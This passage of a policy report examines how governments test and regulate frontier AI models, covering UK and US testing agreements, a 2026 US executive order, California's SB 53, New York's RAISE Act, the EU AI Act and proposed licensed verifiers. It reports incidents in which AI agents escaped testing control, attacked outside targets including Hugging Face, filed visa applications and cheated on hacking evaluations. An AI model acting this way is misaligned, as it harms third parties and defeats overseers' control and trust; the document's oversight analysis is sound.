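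The company writes the system card, so it decides how much of the government's work appears there. OpenAI gave UK AISI's unflattering numbers, and the limitations of those numbers, a separate section. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered, but none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may still have found some that the companies left out or the government kept secret.

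Government testing carries its own risk. In 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation at UK AISI, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute itself disclosed the incident, and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Each organisation that tests a dangerous model is another place from which the model can do damage, so a government that wants early access needs security as good as the developer's.

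### American agreements from 2024 to 2026

The American arrangements began much like the British ones. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models jointly, and later that year OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

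President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the testing continued. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said it had renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to suit the new administration's plans. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that these agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Hadas Gold of CNN reported that the evaluations cover effects on national security and public safety, and that CAISI had already completed more than 40. The announcement did not include Meta.

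The public soon saw less of this work. The Commerce Department gave no reason for removing the part of its website that described the three new agreements. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. UK AISI and CAISI did publish one joint result in July, on the British institute's website, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

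### What the June order covers

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things. Commerce, the department that contains CAISI, has only a consulting role.

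One is a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order sets up no such process for biological weapons, chemical weapons or models that escape human control. A model dangerous only in those ways would fall outside the scheme, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

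The other is a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

These trusted partners are early users of the model, not the "trusted actors" of the Seoul commitments.

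Under the order, the window would last at most 30 days, with no minimum, and would end when the model goes to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports have often described the window more broadly, as 30 days before release. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A month is enough for a set of benchmarks and several rounds of attacks on the safeguards, but it may not be enough to settle a question like the one UK AISI still had about Astra's simulations.

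The order also rules out a veto. Nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise describes a scheme that relies on incentives to take part and does not make release depend on the government's approval.

The NSA's threshold determines only which models the government looks at. The order does not call for anyone to compare that threshold with the ones in developers' safety frameworks.

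### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

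Under the order, the framework should set out how the government will protect a company's secrets and secure the models it receives. Everything else known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), it has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before their release. Sources also said it was still unclear who in government reviews the models and which models count. One of them summed up the definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

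Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objected that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good because both the framework and the government's evaluations are secret. The arrangement may also be unfair to smaller companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the text.

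Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, because a published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what the NSA worries about and let a developer train its model to do well or badly on them. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on who reviews a model, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. The order does not classify those rules, and the White House official who defended keeping them private said only that the government does not "broadcast" everything unclassified. Until the rules are public, outsiders can't check a developer's claim that it followed the framework.

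### The October duty to report incidents

Two months after officials finished the framework, the government asked for something the framework had left out. The visa applications from Anthropic's test model dated from May and August, but the company discovered them only in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

The Super Intelligence Force responded the next day by telling all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full. The Force called the duty "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". The statement did not define an incident, cite a law or name a penalty. It mentioned the agreement Trump had secured with the developers, which is voluntary.

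The demand may well work, because a company that ignored it would risk angering an administration that can hurt it in other ways. But officials would still learn only of incidents that the developer notices and reports, and Anthropic took more than four months to find the first visa application.

The United States therefore has three overlapping arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it covers | When it applies | Duty on the company | What the public sees |
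|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Effects on national security and public safety | Before and after release | Voluntary | Little, since officials told CAISI in June to pause its reports |
| June order and August framework | Advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Voluntary | The order; the framework was still unpublished on 10 September |
| October reporting demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately after an incident | "Not optional", with no stated penalty | What companies disclose |

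### Testers without a veto

In theory, a tester with no power over releases has influence because companies and officials take its findings seriously. What happened in the United States in June 2026 was less encouraging. The government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It let them return after working with the company to strengthen their security. CAISI appears to have tested the models days before the controls were imposed, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision and that neither officials nor companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

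This episode complicates the case for testing by agreement. A supporter could point out that the testers did not need a veto, because another part of the government had one. That veto might also make companies more cautious about what they reveal to CAISI, whose staff are colleagues of the people who can take a model off the market. Britain can more believably promise to be a harmless partner, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is based there.

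The government could make the test compulsory and still leave the decision to the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on a proposal of this kind, in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute objected that such a rule binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with them. The rule would at least stop developers from declining the test, which the present agreements allow.

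Agreements also do nothing about developers who never sign one. UK AISI found in 2026 that two leading models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Government testers can examine such a model without the developer's permission, but usually only after its public release. Early warning about a closed model is still useful because it gives defenders a few months to prepare before models with similar abilities are free to download.

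### Testing a model and verifying a promise

If Astra had attacked outside targets in all 499 of UK AISI's runs, that would have been alarming, but it wouldn't by itself have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI promised to keep a model within the limits of its own safety framework, and UK AISI's published findings describe what Astra did but don't assess whether OpenAI had met that framework.

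A government test helps most with the measurement check. If a developer reports that its model falls below a dangerous level and government testers find that it reaches that level, the developer has to explain the difference. A low score from the government is weaker evidence that the model is below that level. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and in separate work it found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable a model appeared.

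Testers can also do much of the safeguard check by attacking the system and timing how long its safeguards hold. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and a test can't determine whether six hours of resistance is sufficient. Someone has to set that standard beforehand, or the company will decide after it has seen the result.

Test scores cannot settle the threshold check, and government experts can only advise on it. Model tests also contribute little to the action check. UK AISI could have tested Astra for a year without learning whether OpenAI had paused a stage of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as the company reported. CAISI's agreements do allow evaluations after release, so its staff could check whether the public product behaves like the version they examined and still has the safeguards the company described. For the rest of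 the action check, they would need the company's logs and dated records of decisions, which an agreement could include if the developer were willing to share them.

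## The case for making safety commitments enforceable by law

A government that tests models by agreement can examine only what the developer allows. Supporters of legislation think a safety promise counts only if a public authority can demand evidence and punish a breach. Laws in California and the European Union already require much of what companies promised at Seoul, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027.

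### What a legal duty adds

OpenAI's dealings with California illustrate why the power to demand evidence matters. According to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company told state investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and some undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Still, OpenAI gave the larger number to an official who could compel answers. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

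A law also binds a developer's competitors. Under a voluntary promise, a company that holds a model back for three weeks to repair a safeguard may lose customers to a rival that skips the repair. If both would face a serious penalty for skipping it, the careful company is at less of a disadvantage. In a related finding in SB 53, California's legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

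Finally, a statute can protect employees who report a breach. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting one to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a test never took place has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

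The California case also somewhat supports the view that companies are less open with anyone who can punish them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An investigator can obtain facts that nobody would have volunteered but still miss things that an engineer would have told a friendly tester.

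### How three laws turn promises into duties

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 because he thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later, after the bill's author had softened it to overcome industry resistance, he signed SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while innovation continued. SB 53 was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, and Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

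New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that brought the Act close to California's law.

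The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains in detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

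The New York column of this table follows the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same developers, if they develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market; the safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
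| What they must publish | A safety framework; with each new model, a report that summarises risk assessments, results and the role of outside testers | The same | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where these help to reduce risk |
| What goes confidentially to government | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Under the Code, the full framework and a detailed report on each model |
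| Incident reports | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
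| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 |

In both American laws, the fines for breaking the safety rules apply only to large developers, those above the $500 million threshold. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

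New York also comes closer to a registration system. To develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and it must pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can write further reporting rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It cannot refuse permission for a model on safety grounds.

Both states set short deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident" but define the term narrowly, which weakens the requirement. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls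 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, and KQED pointed out that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion is slightly narrower than that, because it covers deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Even so, the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped. The EU's Code probably would have helped, because it lists cyberattacks among the serious incidents that a signatory must report within five days.

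The Commission also has the strongest powers to gather evidence. It can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. SB 53 contains no power of inspection, so California's attorney general has to rely on subpoenas, employees and the documents that companies publish. But the law requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation.

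### The company writes the rule and the state enforces it

SB 53's central requirement is that large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the attorney general can sue for a penalty. This gives legal force to the main promise in the Seoul commitments. For example, a company would break California law if it released a model above a certain threshold without the safeguards its framework requires.

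The first public dispute about this rule arose five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, that OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which it said this model lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

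This dispute shows some of the law's value. The Midas Project had no special access, but it could compare the published framework with the published safety report and make a specific accusation. OpenAI had to give a specific answer. Before January 2026, the company could have ignored the accusation without legal risk.

But the answer depended on OpenAI's own wording and its own measurement. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the documents ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. A court might have to decide what the framework meant,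 and SB 53 gives little guidance on how to read one. The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

A weak framework is a bigger problem. A company could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model is likely to reach it for years. It could then sell a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen and still comply with its framework. The attorney general could act if the company knowingly misled the public about the danger, but not simply because the threshold was too high. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans, and the final text doesn't either. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum amount of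 outside assessment. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law in effect lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

Legislators had considered going further by requiring independent audits starting in 2030. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly, they dropped this requirement, among other changes, to meet opponents' concerns.

This approach may also discourage good frameworks, because the attorney general can much more easily catch a company breaking a promise to run a precise test with a numerical limit than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Companies can also rewrite an inconvenient framework without anyone's approval. They must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law doesn't clearly require them to publish the change before they release a model under it.

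The EU has a partial remedy. Under the Code, signatories must address four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk, justify the level they accept and send the whole framework to the AI Office. The developer still proposes the thresholds, but the Act separately requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a framework is too weak even if the company has fully complied with it. California can require a developer to take the actions its framework promises but has no say in where the developer sets its thresholds.

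### Outdated rules, small firms and conflicting laws

SB 53 avoids the worst of the problem of outdated rules by letting companies set their own danger thresholds. The figures that determine which developers are covered are more likely to become outdated. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train models could build something just as dangerous with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Assembly's later analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature has to vote on them. The European Commission can change its figure without a new Act and can designate a model below that figure as a systemic risk.

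OpenAI's change of position suggests that SB 53's requirements are already out of date. The company lobbied against the bill in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

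That request revived the objection about smaller firms. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a maker of AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also has a commercial interest, but his company would probably gain from stricter rules.

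The objection is weak against SB 53 as it stands. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt from the heavier duties, and a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations is not small in the usual sense. The threshold creates the opposite problem, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would escape the duty to write a framework, however capable its models were. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposal because constant monitoring requires engineers and computing power. A legislature that adopted the proposal would have to decide again which companies to exempt.

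Opponents also warn that a developer could face 50 different state laws as well as national and European ones. So far the two frontier laws, New York's and California's, barely conflict. They require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can satisfy both incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Both states can also accept reports made under federal rules, if those rules are at least roughly as strict as their own. The federal reporting demand of October 2026 would be unlikely to qualify because it didn't define an incident.

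Supporters of a single national rule want federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. They have tried several routes:

- **A ban on state enforcement.** Congress considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and rejected the idea in July 2025. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed a new attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General.
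- **An executive order.** In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the law firm Jones Walker noted.
- **A three-year pause.** In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that the override would apply to state laws on AI development, which is exactly what SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate.

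The dispute was still going on in late November 2026, when the privacy group EPIC argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. An agency's rules can override state law only if Congress has given the agency that power. Congress could also pre-empt state law directly, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

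A national law with its own duties and penalties would address the complaint about conflicting rules without giving up enforcement. Pre-emption without such duties would leave American developers subject only to voluntary arrangements, such as the White House accord, and whatever general consumer law survived.

### Would the fines deter anyone?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from the breach.

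Anthropic is a useful example because its revenue is public. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Suppose a company of this size releases a model one week early by skipping a test that its framework requires, and the new model raises revenue by 5% during that week. The company takes in about $1.3 billion a week, so it gains about $65 million. Assume that the authorities have a one in four chance of detecting the breach and that, if they do, they treat it as a single violation and impose the maximum fine.

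The maximum EU fine depends on which year's revenue the Commission uses, because the Act refers to "the preceding financial year". The table estimates annual revenue for 2025 and 2026 by multiplying each year's third-quarter revenue by four.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a one in four chance | Chance of detection needed to outweigh a $65 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $250,000 | Impossible, even if detection is certain |
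| EU, at 2025 revenue of $5.6 billion | $168 million | $42 million | About 39% |
| EU, at 2026 revenue of $68 billion | About $2 billion | About $510 million | About 3% |

The 5% and the one in four are guesses, but California's result hardly depends on them. Even if the state caught every breach, a single $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Matching the gain in this example would take 65 separate violations, and SB 53 does not specify how to count them. If a court counted each day or each misleading statement separately, the total could rise quickly.

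The EU result is more sensitive to how much time the company gains. If it gained four weeks instead of one, the benefit would be about $260 million, more than the maximum EU fine at 2025 revenue. A cap based on the previous year's revenue can be far out of date for a company growing twelvefold in a year. A slow investigation might help, because in EU competition cases a similar phrase normally refers to the year before the decision, not the year before the offence. On that reading, the cap would grow with the company during the investigation.

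The calculation leaves out a lot. It counts revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so the true gain from an early release would be smaller, unless the extra week also won customers who stayed. The four-quarter estimate for 2026 is probably too high, because the company earned much less at the start of the year. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. But a breach can cost a company much more than the fine if customers leave, injured people sue or the Commission takes the model off the market. Some executives will also obey a law because it is the law. California's fines may therefore still matter, but mostly because a court would have publicly found that the company broke its commitments.

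### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public by claiming that it kept such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

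That last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites two older laws instead. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

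The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only a fine for a company that breaks its framework, while the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes that order as the suit's main aim. Bonta also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

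Even the fines could be larger under the older law, although the maximum is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two defendants, the fines would total at most $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every deceptive message separately. In 2022, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted OpenAI's safety claims in a similar way, the fine could be far above the SB 53 maximum for a single breach.

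OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of its answers to the subpoenas. His point about other laboratories supports industry-wide rules better than it answers the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

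On 12 November, a separate group of plaintiffs, Public Citizen and three other organisations, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could not have sued under SB 53 over a developer breaking its framework, because only the attorney general can recover that law's penalties.

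The state's case is less than three weeks old, and its claims are still allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, and OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case before any trial. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which neither a hired auditor nor UK AISI has a legal right to do. The lawyers could then compare what the company decided, and when, with its public promises.

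## The case for independent verifiers under public licence

A state's lawyers can force a developer to hand over its records, but few of them could tell from an AI agent's transcript whether a safeguard had failed. Some reformers would give that work to specialist private bodies that a government would license and supervise. American legislators call these bodies independent verification organisations. Unlike the auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord, they would need a licence that the government could revoke.

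### Skills, distance and borders

People who can test a frontier model properly are scarce, and developers pay them far more than a civil servant earns. A private verifier can set its own salaries. The sponsors of the main federal proposal also argue that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But their first draft would have let CAISI pay experts above the civil service scale, and Britain has built a strong team inside government. CAISI has about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The shortage of skilled staff in the US government is therefore partly the result of choices that Congress could reverse.

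A licensed verifier would also be less exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. A minister could not dismiss the head of a private firm that way, though an official who grants licences could threaten to withdraw the firm's licence.

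Finally, one verifier's report might satisfy several governments. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil can already rely on a single audit of a device maker by a private body they recognise. Frontier AI has no such scheme yet. Officials in Paris or Seoul would have to trust a licence issued in Washington or Sacramento, and the governments' rules would have to be similar enough for one audit to cover them all.

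### Assurance levels

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He wants to stop AI companies from grading "their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it. The institute has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees, according to The Decoder.

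That month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, based on how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

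To check OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026, for example, an auditor at a low level might read the company's account of the pause and logs the company had selected. To reach the top level, an auditor would have to establish that the logs were genuine and that training had not continued on other machines.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to inspect the inside of models, training processes, and the company's records of its decisions and its allocation of computing power. With that access, an auditor could carry out the action check. The auditor would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

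An accreditation programme would certify the auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also propose protecting auditors from legal action over good-faith work, provided they followed established best practice. They want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit.

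This is still a proposal, and no developer has to follow it. The Decoder reports that, even without a law, insurers and business customers could push developers into audits by demanding them before signing a contract.

### California's SB 813

California began setting up a licensing scheme when SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate verifiers, which have to show expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency designates the first verifier at the deadline, the first report will arrive in 2029.

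*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer can ignore the verifiers, or it can hire one and presumably negotiate what the verifier will see and how much it will be paid.

Earlier versions of the bill encouraged developers to take part by offering them protection from liability. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under another version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the protection, which was good for anyone a certified model might injure but removed the strongest incentive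 for developers to volunteer. The bill would still let the state identify competent verifiers, which would be useful if another law or an insurer later required developers to use one.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal would make verification compulsory. It began as the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would also have overridden state laws. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to retain a verifier licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that the draft extended an idea from Illinois, where the legislature had just passed a bill requiring third-party audits.

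Most Democrats thought the override of state laws was too broad, and Transformer judged that it had almost ended the draft's chances of passing in this Congress. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, described in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a third party, which needs no licence, to audit every year whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself is good enough.

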